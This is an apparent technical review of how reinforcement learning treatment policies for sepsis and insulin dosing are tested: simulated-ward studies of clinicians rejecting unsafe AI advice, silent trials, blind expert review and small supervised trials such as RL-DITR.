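Developers can allow for partial adherence when they train a policy. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) also lets the system withhold advice when the advice matters little. But developers first need to know how people respond to advice, and a single number may not describe that.

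Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, gave 24 intensive care clinicians four sepsis cases, three of them with computer advice. Some clinicians ignored the advice, some accepted or rejected it as a whole, and some took at least part of it every time. Others negotiated, following one part and changing or delaying another. For a ventilated 76-year-old with low blood pressure, the system advised raising the vasopressor dose and leaving fluids unchanged, while most senior doctors who saw the case without advice wanted more fluids and the same vasopressor dose. A doctor who compromised by raising both would give a treatment that neither the system nor those senior doctors had proposed, so neither policy's value would predict the result.

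Khosravi and Huo (2026) argue in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* that a hospital should keep pairing clinicians with an AI only if the two together beat both the human alone and the AI alone. They reanalysed 8,723 readings of chest X-rays and possible melanomas. In all six settings, clinicians with AI scored higher than clinicians without it but lower than the AI alone. Two of the gains over unaided clinicians could be due to chance. In a coding benchmark they cite, people and AI together did better than either alone, passing 31.11% of tasks, compared with 18.89% for people and 0.67% for the AI.

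Those tasks have known answers, but nobody knows the best dose for a patient with sepsis. A simulated ward can therefore show how doctors respond to the system's advice, but not whether patients would benefit.

### The AI Clinician and four hazards

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known sepsis policy, the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor. The researchers trained it on records from 17,083 patients, using four-hour time blocks, 750 patient states and 25 dose combinations. They estimated that the policy had a higher value than the clinicians' own decisions, and found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations. Both findings come from past records, so unrecorded differences in severity could affect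 them.

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) studied the narrower question of how often the AI Clinician recommends something plainly dangerous. They worked with expert clinicians to define four hazards, then counted how often each occurred in doctors' recorded treatment decisions.

| Hazardous decision | Recorded situations | Doctors did it in |
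|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour, with mean blood pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 54% |
| Maximum vasopressor, with mean pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, with low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 661 | 54% |
| Maximum fluid, with adequate blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 37% |

The AI Clinician recommended significantly fewer hazardous decisions than the doctors made in three of the four situations. The exception was the third situation, which had by far the fewest cases. Across all 984,269 decision points, it recommended 20,079 hazardous decisions, about 6% fewer than the doctors made. The researchers then retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision, which reduced the total to 18,929, or 12% fewer than the doctors made.

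The comparison may be unfair to the doctors. They more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, so they may have tolerated it deliberately. Some of the patients were also probably dying. The retrained policy also had an advantage because the researchers counted its hazards using the same data and definitions they had used to train it.

The estimated values are harder to believe. Off-policy evaluation gave values of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. Sivaraman and colleagues, who rebuilt the AI Clinician for their own study, give the possible range as −100 to 100. If the same range applies here, 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died.

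The count of hazards is the more useful result because it doesn't depend on such an estimate. Even the retrained policy recommended a hazardous decision about once in every 52 decision points, and whether those recommendations harm patients depends on whether doctors notice them.

### Thirty-eight doctors on a simulated ward

To find out, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, brought 38 intensive care doctors to a simulation suite at Imperial College London. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, one at a time:

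1. The doctor examined a mannequin, a bedside chart, a handover note and a working vital signs monitor. A researcher played the nurse and gave standard answers to questions.
2. The doctor chose doses of fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour, rated their own confidence and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion.
3. A screen showed the doses that an AI system supposedly recommended, with four explanations.
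4. The doctor said how far they agreed, then answered the questions from step 2 again.
5. The doctor said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, including a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure. The advice for the first patient was always safe, to establish some trust. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind.

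Doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the 152 safe ones (21% to 37%). If requests for a senior opinion also count as catching the error, the figure for unsafe advice rises to 92%.

The study's abstract compares that 92% with the 29%, but the 29% leaves out requests for help. Doctors wanted a senior opinion after 36% of the safe recommendations, so the comparable figure for safe advice must be between 36% and 65%. The 92% also depends on the assumption that the senior doctor would have rejected the advice. And doctors had wanted help in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, so a request doesn't prove they had noticed something wrong. Junior doctors asked far more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), so this safeguard depends on a senior colleague being available.

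Two of the 38 doctors (5%), both junior, stopped an unsafe recommendation but let it go ahead after the nurse challenged them. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as 18%.

### How far the advice moved the doses

Doctors can refuse a recommendation and still be influenced by it. They changed at least one dose in 46% of cases after seeing the advice. They changed the vasopressor dose by an average of 0.01 micrograms per kilogram per minute after safe advice and 0.08 after unsafe advice. In the Utah and Idaho trial, a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 was enough to trigger the early start of vasopressin, so a shift of 0.08 is not trivial. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for a second opinion.

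An earlier study, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), tested real recommendations from the AI Clinician. In it, 86 intensive care doctors viewed patient records on a computer screen. Different doctors saw different information alongside the same patient's record, and the researchers compared their doses with those of doctors who saw only the record.

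| Added information | Difference in fluid (mL per hour) | Difference in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Doses other doctors had given | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

Only the two AI conditions differed significantly from showing doctors the record alone, and adding an explanation made no further difference. The advice didn't reliably make doctors more consistent. Their doses varied less when the recommended dose was lower than usual, but more when it was higher.

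Both studies found that advice changes prescriptions, but the sizes of the changes aren't directly comparable. Doctors in the simulated ward had already committed to a dose, which may have made them reluctant to change it. On a real ward, the advice might appear before the doctor has formed an opinion, so it could have more influence.

### Where the doctors looked

Developers often hope explanations will help doctors recognize bad advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, using glasses that recorded where doctors looked in the simulated ward. The glasses produced usable data for 19 of the 38 doctors.

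These doctors' eyes came to rest on the AI screen an average of 962 times per case when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. The explanations averaged 94 for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small group. Doctors rated the explanations highly, at 3.2 out of 4, but how useful they found each type was unrelated to how much they looked at it.

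This is weak evidence against explanations in general, because the researchers showed the same explanations for a given patient whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so doctors could not have used them to tell which they were seeing. The on-screen study used the real system's explanations, which listed the five measurements that mattered most, but it did not test whether they helped doctors reject dangerous doses.

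### How the design affects the numbers

The 83% figure is probably too high for a real ward because of how the simulation was designed. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and made the unsafe doses extreme. Other doctors who tried the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. This gave every participant the same clear test, but a real policy's errors may be less obvious, such as a dose slightly too high for many hours, and doctors would probably miss more of those. The study also could not measure how often doctors accept errors that most of them would make themselves.

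The doctors had reason to be suspicious of the advice, because a third of it was unsafe and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients. On a real ward, doctors would probably check less carefully after weeks of sensible recommendations. No researcher would ask them after every case whether they wanted to stop the treatment, either.

The doctors were under no time pressure. The effect of haste would depend on how the hospital set up the system. If accepting a recommendation took one click and changing it took five, busy doctors would probably let more unsafe doses through. If the recommendation were only a number in the corner of a screen, they might ignore good and bad advice alike.

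The 29% could be too high for a system that doctors have learned to trust. Intensive care doctors normally set a blood pressure target and let the nurse adjust the drug, so an exact hourly dose may have seemed strange. Rejecting safe advice isn't always a mistake, because "safe" meant only that the dose was not dangerous, and the doctors' own first choices for the same patient varied widely.

The 17% miss rate could look worse than it is because each case ended after one decision, before the mannequin could respond to the dose. On a real ward, a doctor who accepted too much vasopressor might see the blood pressure climb and reduce the dose within minutes.

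### When the system is rarely wrong

If 2% of a system's recommendations are unsafe, close to the AI Clinician's rate of hazardous decisions, 1,000 recommendations would include 20 unsafe ones. Doctors who respond as they did in the simulation would reject about 17 of these and let three or four through. They would also reject 284 of the 980 safe ones, so 94% of the recommendations they reject would be safe, compared with 41% in the simulation.

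Whether this is a good bargain depends on the stakes. Let $b$ be the average benefit of following a safe recommendation instead of usual practice, $h$ the average harm of following an unsafe one, and $p$ the share of recommendations that are unsafe. If doctors return to usual practice whenever they reject the advice, the average gains over usual practice are

$$\text{policy alone: }(1-p)\,b-p\,h\qquad\text{pair: }0.71\,(1-p)\,b-0.17\,p\,h$$

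The pair therefore beats both the policy alone and the doctors alone when

$$\frac{0.29\,(1-p)}{0.83\,p}<\frac{h}{b}<\frac{0.71\,(1-p)}{0.17\,p}$$

| Share of advice that is unsafe | Unsafe recommendations followed, per 1,000 | Pair beats both if harm is this many times the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| One third, as in the simulation | 57 | 0.7 to 8 |
| 2% | 3.4 | 17 to 205 |
| 0.1% | 0.17 | 349 to 4,172 |

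If 2% of recommendations are unsafe, the doctor's check is worth having when an unsafe dose does at least 17 times as much harm as a safe recommendation does good. That seems likely when the unsafe dose could kill and the safe one is a small improvement. As errors become rarer, the check prevents less harm, while doctors still reject the same share of safe advice. The calculation assumes that they reject useful and useless safe advice equally often. If they mostly reject safe advice that would have made little difference, patients lose less benefit from the check.

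Small risks also add up over a stay. A system that advises every four hours makes 30 recommendations in five days. If 2% of these are unsafe and doctors miss 17% of the unsafe ones, about 10% of patients would receive at least one unsafe dose, assuming the errors are independent. If doctors became less watchful and missed 34%, the figure would be nearly 19%. Errors would probably cluster in the sickest patients, so fewer patients would be affected, but some more than once.

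The relevant miss rate is therefore the rate among doctors who have grown used to good advice, and measuring it in a simulated ward is slow. If only 2% of the advice were unsafe, the researchers would need 3,800 cases to observe the same 76 unsafe recommendations. At six cases each, that would take more than 600 doctors, and none would have had weeks to get used to the system.

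## Running silently beside the real system

In the simulated ward, staff treated a mannequin using advice written by researchers. A hospital also needs to know what a policy would recommend for its own patients, based on the data in its computers at that moment. A silent trial can show this while hiding the recommendations from the staff. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places silent trials after simulator tests and before the policy controls even a small share of real decisions.

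### From live record to stored recommendation

A hospital could test the vasopressin rule like this:

1. At 10:00, the program reads a patient's record, including the blood pressure from the monitor, the current norepinephrine dose and a laboratory result from blood drawn at 7:40.
2. It computes an action, which is to start vasopressin.
3. It stores that action with the time and the inputs exactly as they stood at 10:00. The staff see nothing, and the program has no connection to the drug pumps.
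4. The doctors decide to wait, and the program stores their decision too.
5. At 11:00, the program reads the updated record and starts again. Weeks later, analysts compare the stored actions with what the staff did.

In a car, engineers can enforce the separation physically. *EDGAR* (2023) describes a research vehicle with a mode in which the sensors and computers run while the steering, brakes and accelerator are electronically cut off from them.

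The program has to store its inputs because hospital records change afterwards. If a nurse enters a 9:50 dose change at 10:25, the finished record contains a dose that was not in the record at 10:00, when the program ran. Analysts can rerun the policy on the finished record and count how often its recommendation differs from the original one. Those differences come from late or corrected data, and a study that used only finished records would usually miss them.

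### What analysts can measure

| Possible problem | What analysts calculate |
|---|---|
| Missing or late inputs | Share of decisions with a value missing, and the age of each value when the program used it |
| Unfamiliar states | Distance from each live state to the most similar states in the training data |
| Unstable advice | Changes in the recommended dose while the patient stays much the same |
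| Extreme advice | Share of recommendations beyond limits that clinicians set beforehand |
| Disagreement with staff | Share of decisions that differ, and by how much |
| Differences between groups | All of these figures by age, sex, ethnicity, diagnosis and ward |

Missing inputs can affect most of the patients a policy is meant for. In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained an insulin policy called GLUCOSE on past records. When they tested it on a database of records from other hospitals, they kept 649 patients and excluded 4,838 because the records didn't give clear doses or times for insulin or for drugs that support the circulation. That database is known for such gaps, so a hospital's live records may have fewer. A silent trial would measure the difference, and Desman and colleagues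 say that GLUCOSE needs one before a clinical trial.

Silent running can also expose a badly chosen test group. *DEPLOYR*, which presents software for running models on live hospital records, warns about studies that select patients using information that only becomes available later. For example, a study might include only patients who spent more than 24 hours in intensive care. Nobody knows at hour 3 which patients those will be, so a live policy would also advise on patients who die or leave within a day, whom the study excluded.

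Hourly recommendations accumulate much faster than patients do. Twenty-five patients who each stay five days produce 3,000 recommendations. If none of the 25 gets an extreme recommendation, the share of all patients who would get one could still be as high as 11%.

### Why predictions are easier to check

When the program that predicts kidney blockage in infants ran on live cases, its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, according to *The silent trial*. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. After the team corrected the causes, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91. The team could measure the failure easily because each infant's outcome eventually became known, whatever the program had predicted. That outcome was still partly a human decision, since the team counted a kidney as blocked if the infant had surgery.

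A policy's recommendation has no such outcome to compare with. If the doctors waited at 10:00, what happens to the patient is evidence about waiting, whatever the policy recommended.

The doctors' decisions also determine the policy's next inputs. At 11:00, the patient still isn't on vasopressin, so the rule again recommends starting it, and at noon it does so a third time. The log now contains the same disagreement three times, and no record of how the rule would have managed the patient once the drug was running.

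This limits the test most for policies that depart furthest from current practice. As Zhao points out, a policy can work well in the states that current care produces but badly in those its own actions lead to. The vasopressin rule would have started the drug in 87% of patients, while doctors started it in 31%. In a silent trial, at least 56% of similar patients would therefore never get the drug the rule recommended, and the trial could not observe the states that would follow.

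Driving researchers have a partial solution. *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing* (Wang, Storms and Winner, 2022) uses a method in which a person or an existing system drives the real car, while a virtual car receives the same sensor data and acts on its own choices in a virtual world. But once the virtual car brakes where the real one didn't, the real traffic can't react to it. Any reaction has to be simulated, which introduces errors.

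### When staff happen to agree

Some patients will get exactly the treatment the policy would have chosen, and it is tempting to judge the policy by how they do. Suppose a silent trial covers 500 patients with 20 decisions each, and the doctors agree with the policy 90% of the time, independently at each decision. The chance that a patient's whole course matches is

$$0.9^{20}\approx0.12$$

so about 61 of the 500 patients match throughout.

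Agreement is often much lower than 90%. *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* reports that a policy for giving steroids in sepsis agreed with doctors on 63% of daily decisions. The average stay was about nine days, and at that rate the policy would match the doctors on every day of only 1.6% of nine-day stays. GLUCOSE recommended the same insulin dose as clinicians 27% of the time in one set of records and 20% in the other.

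The matching patients are not a random sample either, because doctors and policies tend to choose the same treatment in easy cases. Suppose half the patients are routine and half are complicated, and the treatments in dispute make no difference to survival.

| | Routine patients | Complicated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement at each decision | 97% | 83% |
| Courses that match at all 20 decisions | 54% | 2.4% |
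| Patients who die | 10% | 40% |

Average agreement is still 90%, but 28% of courses now match because the disagreements are concentrated in complicated patients. About 96% of the matching patients are routine. Their death rate is 11%, compared with 30% for everyone else, so a worthless policy appears to save many lives.

Desman and colleagues found that patients spent the most time in the target glucose range when their doses were close to the ones GLUCOSE recommended. This could have a similar explanation. When a patient's glucose is steady and normal, there is little reason to give insulin, so the clinician's dose is close to the policy's, and the patient stays in range anyway.

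Importance weights can correct for recorded differences, but they may leave almost no usable data. In *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, the effective sample size for a sedation policy was 3 out of 2,531 patients in one hospital group and 8 out of 274 in another. A longer silent trial would help only slowly. In the example above, it would take about 8,300 patients to find 100 complicated ones whose treatment matched the policy throughout.

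### What published trials have measured

In 2026, Lana Tikhomirov of Adelaide University and colleagues published *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*. They searched three databases for work from 2015 to 2025, found 891 articles and included 75. The studies differed widely in what they called a silent trial, why they ran one and what they reported. The overwhelming majority reported technical scores such as AUC. Far fewer checked the system's outputs against what clinicians found in the same setting, and those checks varied a lot in thoroughness. The studies also paid relatively little attention to how staff would use the system or whether anyone had consulted them.

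Most of those technical scores require a right answer for each case, so they don't carry over to a dosing policy. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that silent trials have no formal guidelines yet. Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration, is developing some. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, who co-authored the review, would like silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt an AI tool. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a broader review, looked for studies of any kind that evaluated medical AI after development. It found only 18, and silent trials were one of five categories of study.

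A silent trial can be useful even when it is too short to reveal the outcomes, as a lung cancer study shows. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial program on 13,802 chest X-rays in Greater Manchester over two months in 2024. The program looks for 124 kinds of abnormality, and the hospitals had to choose which ones should move an X-ray to the front of the queue.

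Two months was too short to find out which patients had cancer, so the researchers measured sensitivity in 1,282 earlier patients with confirmed lung cancer. They used the silent trial to measure how many ordinary X-rays each list of abnormalities would flag.

| Abnormalities on the list | Known cancers flagged | Ordinary X-rays flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 91% | 11% |
| 32 (chosen) | 96% | 22% |
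| 41 | 97% | 38% |

The silent trial gave the hospitals a good estimate of the extra work, which they could not have got from the cancer patients alone. The accuracy figures are less informative. Bramley and colleagues estimate that 99.95% of patients whose X-rays the program doesn't flag are free of detectable lung cancer, but they assumed that only 1% of all the patients had it, so 99% would be free of it even without the program. They also left out cancers that the original X-ray report had missed, so the study can't show whether the program would catch cancers that radiologists overlook.

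### Silent trials of reinforcement learning

Published silent trials of reinforcement learning policies are rare in medicine. None of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed stopped at one.

The best-documented attempt involves the AI Clinician sepsis policy. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* summarizes a plan by Imperial College London to run it in shadow mode at two National Health Service trusts and compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a registry entry for the follow-up study, describes how the researchers did this by giving off-duty intensive care doctors batches of patient data with identities disguised. The doctors could judge the advice without it influencing the patients' treatment, but reviewing batches is a weaker test of whether the system can keep up with a live ward.

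The design had other limits. TrialX's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* lists an intensive care stay of more than 24 hours among the entry criteria, but a live system can't select patients this way. FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* gives the planned enrolment as 15. Even if all 15 were patients and none received dangerous advice, the true share of patients who would receive it could be as high as 18%. Imperial does not appear to have published the results.

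Outside medicine, "shadow mode" often means something other than a silent trial. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes Tesla's shadow mode as a way of choosing which driving data to collect from customers' cars. In *Stepping Out of the Shadows* (2024), the term refers to a training method in which the learning program takes over from the existing controller wherever it predicts better results, so its actions affect the system.

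An industrial example comes closer, although it used recorded data and a controller that plans with a predictive model instead of a reinforcement learning policy. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) calls its test "advisor mode". At each step, the controller received the plant's recorded state and recommended an action, and the test then moved to the next recorded state regardless of the recommendation. The evidence that the advice would have improved production came from the controller's own predictions, which could be wrong if its model of the plant was wrong.

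### Blind review of disagreements

To judge who was right, experts can review the cases of disagreement instead of only counting them. In *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), clinicians examined past patients for whom a sepsis policy's results looked most different from the record. One patient was recovering well after an operation, and the staff had already reduced or stopped fluids and vasopressors. The policy recommended restarting both at larger doses, which would probably have increased the risk of fluid in the lungs. The clinicians also noticed that the underlying model predicted almost no change in blood pressure after a vasopressor, although the drug works within half an hour.

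A reviewer who knows which treatment came from a computer may judge it more harshly or more leniently. In a blind review, experts see the record as it stood at the time of the decision and the two treatments, unlabelled and in random order. They say which they prefer and whether either is dangerous. They shouldn't see what happened to the patient, because that outcome followed the staff's choice and would bias the comparison.

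Suppose a silent trial records 20,000 decisions and the policy disagrees with the staff on 2,000 of them. Experts review 100 of those at random, each from a different patient, and think the policy's choice was worse in 50. That suggests the policy would make a worse choice than the staff in about 5% of all decisions, with a margin of error of roughly one percentage point. The margin accounts for the random selection of cases, but not for the possibility that the experts are wrong. Analysts should review the most extreme disagreements separately, since a random sample of 100 could easily miss a rare and dangerous one.

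Such a review can be fairly cheap. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, ten clinicians judged lists of diagnoses and orders without knowing whether a program or another clinician had produced them. Each received $1,000 for reviewing 80 patient visits, or $12.50 a visit. Intensive care records would probably take longer.

In a blind comparison by Desman and colleagues, two senior intensive care doctors rated GLUCOSE's insulin doses for 20 past patients alongside doses from eight clinicians. GLUCOSE scored at least as well as the clinicians on safety, effectiveness and acceptability. Twenty patients are too few to rule out rare dangerous doses, and a silent trial could supply more revealing cases. The largest disagreements in the records came at glucose levels of about 140, near the bottom of the recommended range, where clinicians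 gave about 6 units of insulin and GLUCOSE would have given about 2. A panel could judge which dose was more sensible in those cases, where the choice matters most.

Blinding can fail if the policy's doses look unusual. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* proposes testing whether clinicians can tell a program's treatment recommendations from real doctors' decisions. This test is a useful check on the blinding but a poor measure of the policy's quality, because a policy that improved on current practice might be easy to spot.

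The staff treating the patient can also do the comparison themselves, as long as they decide first. In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), five nurses and five junior doctors in Singapore could question a chatbot about a patient only after making their own decision. They then recorded whether its advice matched what they had agreed with the senior doctor, if they had consulted one. They knew things about the patient that were not in the chart, but they were also judging the advice against a decision they had already made.

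If reviewers estimate how the patient would have done under each treatment, instead of only choosing one, analysts can use those estimates to annotate the actions that weren't taken. Reviewers should also see some cases in which the policy and the staff agreed, because a policy trained on a hospital's records may have learned the hospital's mistakes.

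## First use on real patients under supervision

After a silent trial, researchers can show the policy's recommendations to staff, who may act on them. This is a live test even if a doctor approves every dose, because each accepted recommendation changes what a patient receives. The test therefore runs in closed loop and can supply outcomes that a silent trial can't, but it can also harm people.

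Supervised first use is safer than ordinary use because doctors approve each action, doses stay within fixed limits, only a few patients take part, and the researchers decide beforehand what would make them stop. Suppose 2% of a policy's recommendations are unsafe and doctors miss 17% of those, as they did in the simulated ward. If 20 patients get ten recommendations each, about four of the 200 will be unsafe, and patients will probably receive at most one of them. If 10,000 patients got ten recommendations each with no doctor checking, they would receive about 2,000 unsafe doses.

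### Limits and stopping rules

A hospital that limits each change in dose also needs a ceiling on the dose itself. If a policy can raise an insulin dose by at most 20% a day, 10 units can still become about 25 after five days. Limits also affect the evidence about the policy. If it recommends 15 units and the limit cuts this to 12, the patient's response shows the effect of 12 units rather than the recommended 15.

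A stopping rule specifies an event and how many times it may happen before the trial ends. The table shows how often two such rules would stop a trial of 16 patients, depending on how many patients the policy really harms.

| True rate of severe harm | Stop at the first case | Stop at the second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% of trials | 1% of trials |
| 5% | 56% | 19% |
| 15% | 93% | 72% |

The stricter rule stops more trials of dangerous policies, but also more trials of fairly safe ones. Neither rule reliably stops a trial when the true rate of harm is 5%, which would be alarming if the harm were severe. Even the stricter rule would let 44% of such trials finish.

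Researchers can also loosen supervision in stages. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes Utah's October 2026 acne-prescribing pilot, though it does not describe the system as reinforcement learning. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions daily after the system has issued them in a second stage of 500 patients, and then checks a weekly sample. Another agreement, described by the Utah Department of Commerce, sets numerical conditions for an AI that handles prescription renewals. Physicians must agree with it on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review before the prescription goes out, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. These conditions measure agreement with physicians, so an error that both make would not count against the system.

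### How RL-DITR learned to dose insulin

RL-DITR, which recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, is one of the few reinforcement learning policies that have gone all the way from patient records to use on a hospital ward. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes each stage.

The researchers trained and tested it on records of 12,981 patients from two Shanghai hospitals, covering 119,941 days of treatment. They divided each day into seven periods around meals and bedtime. First they trained a *patient model*, a learned simulator with two parts:

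$$s_{t+1},\,r_t=f_T(s_t,a_t),\qquad y_t=f_P(s_t)$$

The function $f_T$ takes the patient's state and an insulin dose of 1 to 40 units, and predicts the next state and the reward. The function $f_P$ predicts the patient's glucose and whether it is in the target range of 3.9 to 10.0 millimoles per litre (70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre).

The reward depends on glucose and ranges from −1 to 1. Every reading below 3.9 earns −1, so the reward discourages low glucose but penalizes a life-threatening low no more than a slight one.

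The dosing policy learned from the records and the patient model together. In simplified form, training minimized

$$L=-\sum_t R_t\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\sum_t\hat R_t\ln\pi(\hat a_t\mid s_t)+L_{\text{SL}}$$

The first sum makes a recorded dose more likely if high rewards followed it. The second does the same for doses $\hat a_t$ that the policy tried in the patient model, using the predicted future reward $\hat R_t$. The last term penalizes differences from the doses doctors gave. This keeps the policy near current practice, where the patient model had the most training data, so the policy is less likely to learn doses that look good only because of the model's errors.

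To make a recommendation, the program simulates the next seven periods under different sequences of doses. It keeps the ten most promising sequences at each step and recommends the best one at the end.

### Tests before the trial

The patient model's next-day glucose predictions had a correlation of about 0.7 with the real readings. The average error was 2.13 millimoles per litre in one set of test records and 2.28 in another. These errors are about as large as the width of the range the doctors later aimed for before meals, 5.6 to 7.8, so the model could easily miss a dangerous low.

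The policy's doses differed from the doctors' by an average of 1.10 units in the first set and 1.20 in the second. This shows that the policy had learned to imitate doctors, which the last term in its training rewards, but not that its doses were better. Patients whose real doses were close to the recommended ones also had better glucose control. As with GLUCOSE, this may be because doctors and policies agree more often about easy patients.

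Next, in a blinded comparison, fifteen doctors and the policy recommended 226 insulin doses for 40 past patients. A panel of three specialists set the reference doses.

| Who chose the dose | Average difference from the panel |
|---|---|
| Doctors with 1–3 years' experience | 1.46 units |
| Doctors with 4–7 years' experience | 1.27 units |
| RL-DITR | 1.18 units |
| Doctors with 8–20 years' experience | 0.95 units |

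In a second comparison, specialists saw RL-DITR's plan beside the one the treating doctors had used, without knowing which was which. They preferred RL-DITR's plan in 64.2% of judgments, and in 65.8% when they repeated the review at least two weeks later. Three experts each judged 40 cases, so 64.2% is 77 of 120 judgments. If the experts tended to agree with one another, the margin of error could be as large as 15 percentage points. The second review shows that the experts were consistent, but they could have made the same mistakes both times. The first panel also came from Zhongshan Hospital, which had supplied some of the training records, so part of the agreement may reflect that hospital's habits.

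In May 2022, three endocrinologists at Zhongshan reviewed 40 of the system's plans for 20 current patients. The patients received the plans that the doctors adopted, so this was a live test before the formal trial began. In a repeat review at least two weeks later, the doctors adopted 77.5% of the plans, noticeably more than at first. Wang and colleagues interpret the increase as growing trust, but the doctors may also have been checking less carefully, and the adoption rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

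### The trial in 16 patients

The formal trial ran on one ward at Zhongshan from June to October 2022. Sixteen patients received doses based on RL-DITR's recommendations for up to five days. The trial excluded people who had acute complications of diabetes, severe heart, liver or kidney disease, or surgery during their stay, according to its registry entry, Fudan University's *Insulin Titration System Based on Deep Learning*. These exclusions protected the patients most likely to come to harm, but the results therefore don't apply to them.

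Doctors kept control of every dose. The system read the patient's record and displayed a plan in the hospital's usual insulin-ordering screen, where the doctor could choose "adopt" or "reject". The doctor in charge confirmed the doses twice a day. Patients started the trial on their existing insulin regimen, and their other diabetes drugs stayed the same throughout. Doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. The paper doesn't report why they rejected the others or what they gave instead.

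Nurses measured glucose from a finger prick seven times a day. Patients also wore continuous sensors, which gave a fuller record of glucose, but the doctors did not use the sensor data to choose doses. The researchers left the sensors' alarms off, so staff got no warning from them of a low reading at night.

| Measure | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean glucose (millimoles per litre) | 11.1 | 8.6 |
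| Before meals | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| After meals | 12.3 | 9.7 |
| Time between 3.9 and 10.0 | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time below 3.9 | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Glucose fell substantially, and patients spent hardly any more time with low readings. But the trial had no control group, so it can't show how much of the fall was due to RL-DITR. The patients had come into hospital because their glucose was too high, and there they ate standard meals and received close attention from specialists, so their glucose would probably have fallen anyway.

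To decide how many patients the trial needed, the researchers used earlier studies and the hospital's past patients to estimate how glucose changes when doctors adjust insulin themselves. They expected mean glucose to start at about 11 and fall by 2.5. In the trial, it started at 11.1 and fell by 2.5, which suggests that RL-DITR did about as well as doctors would have done without it.

A similar fall in glucose occurred with a system that doesn't use reinforcement learning. *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested iNCDSS, which predicts insulin doses from past records. Average glucose in 23 patients fell from 11.3 to 7.9 over about seven days. The longer treatment may explain why glucose fell further.

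No patient in the RL-DITR trial had severe low glucose, which the researchers defined as a reading below 2.2 mmol/L or an episode that required another person's help. None had dangerously high glucose with a build-up of ketones, the acids that form when the body lacks insulin. With only 16 patients, the true rate of such events could be as high as 17%. That limit also applies only when a doctor checks every dose. If the doctors rejected the most dangerous recommendations, the rate without their checks would be higher.

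### Later trials

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial with a control group. The trial randomly assigned 149 patients at three Chinese hospitals to receive insulin doses either set by iNCDSS and approved by a doctor, or set by senior endocrinologists.

Over five days, patients in the iNCDSS group spent 76.4% of the time in the target range, compared with 73.6% in the doctors' group. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). The lower end of the interval was above −6, the threshold the researchers had set beforehand for calling the system "non-inferior". The interval also includes zero, so the trial doesn't show that iNCDSS was better.

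In its uncontrolled trial, iNCDSS appeared to lower glucose by 3.4 millimoles per litre. In the randomized trial, average sensor glucose in the iNCDSS group was only about 0.25 lower than in the doctors' group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two figures measure different things, but the contrast suggests ordinary hospital care accounted for most of the earlier fall.

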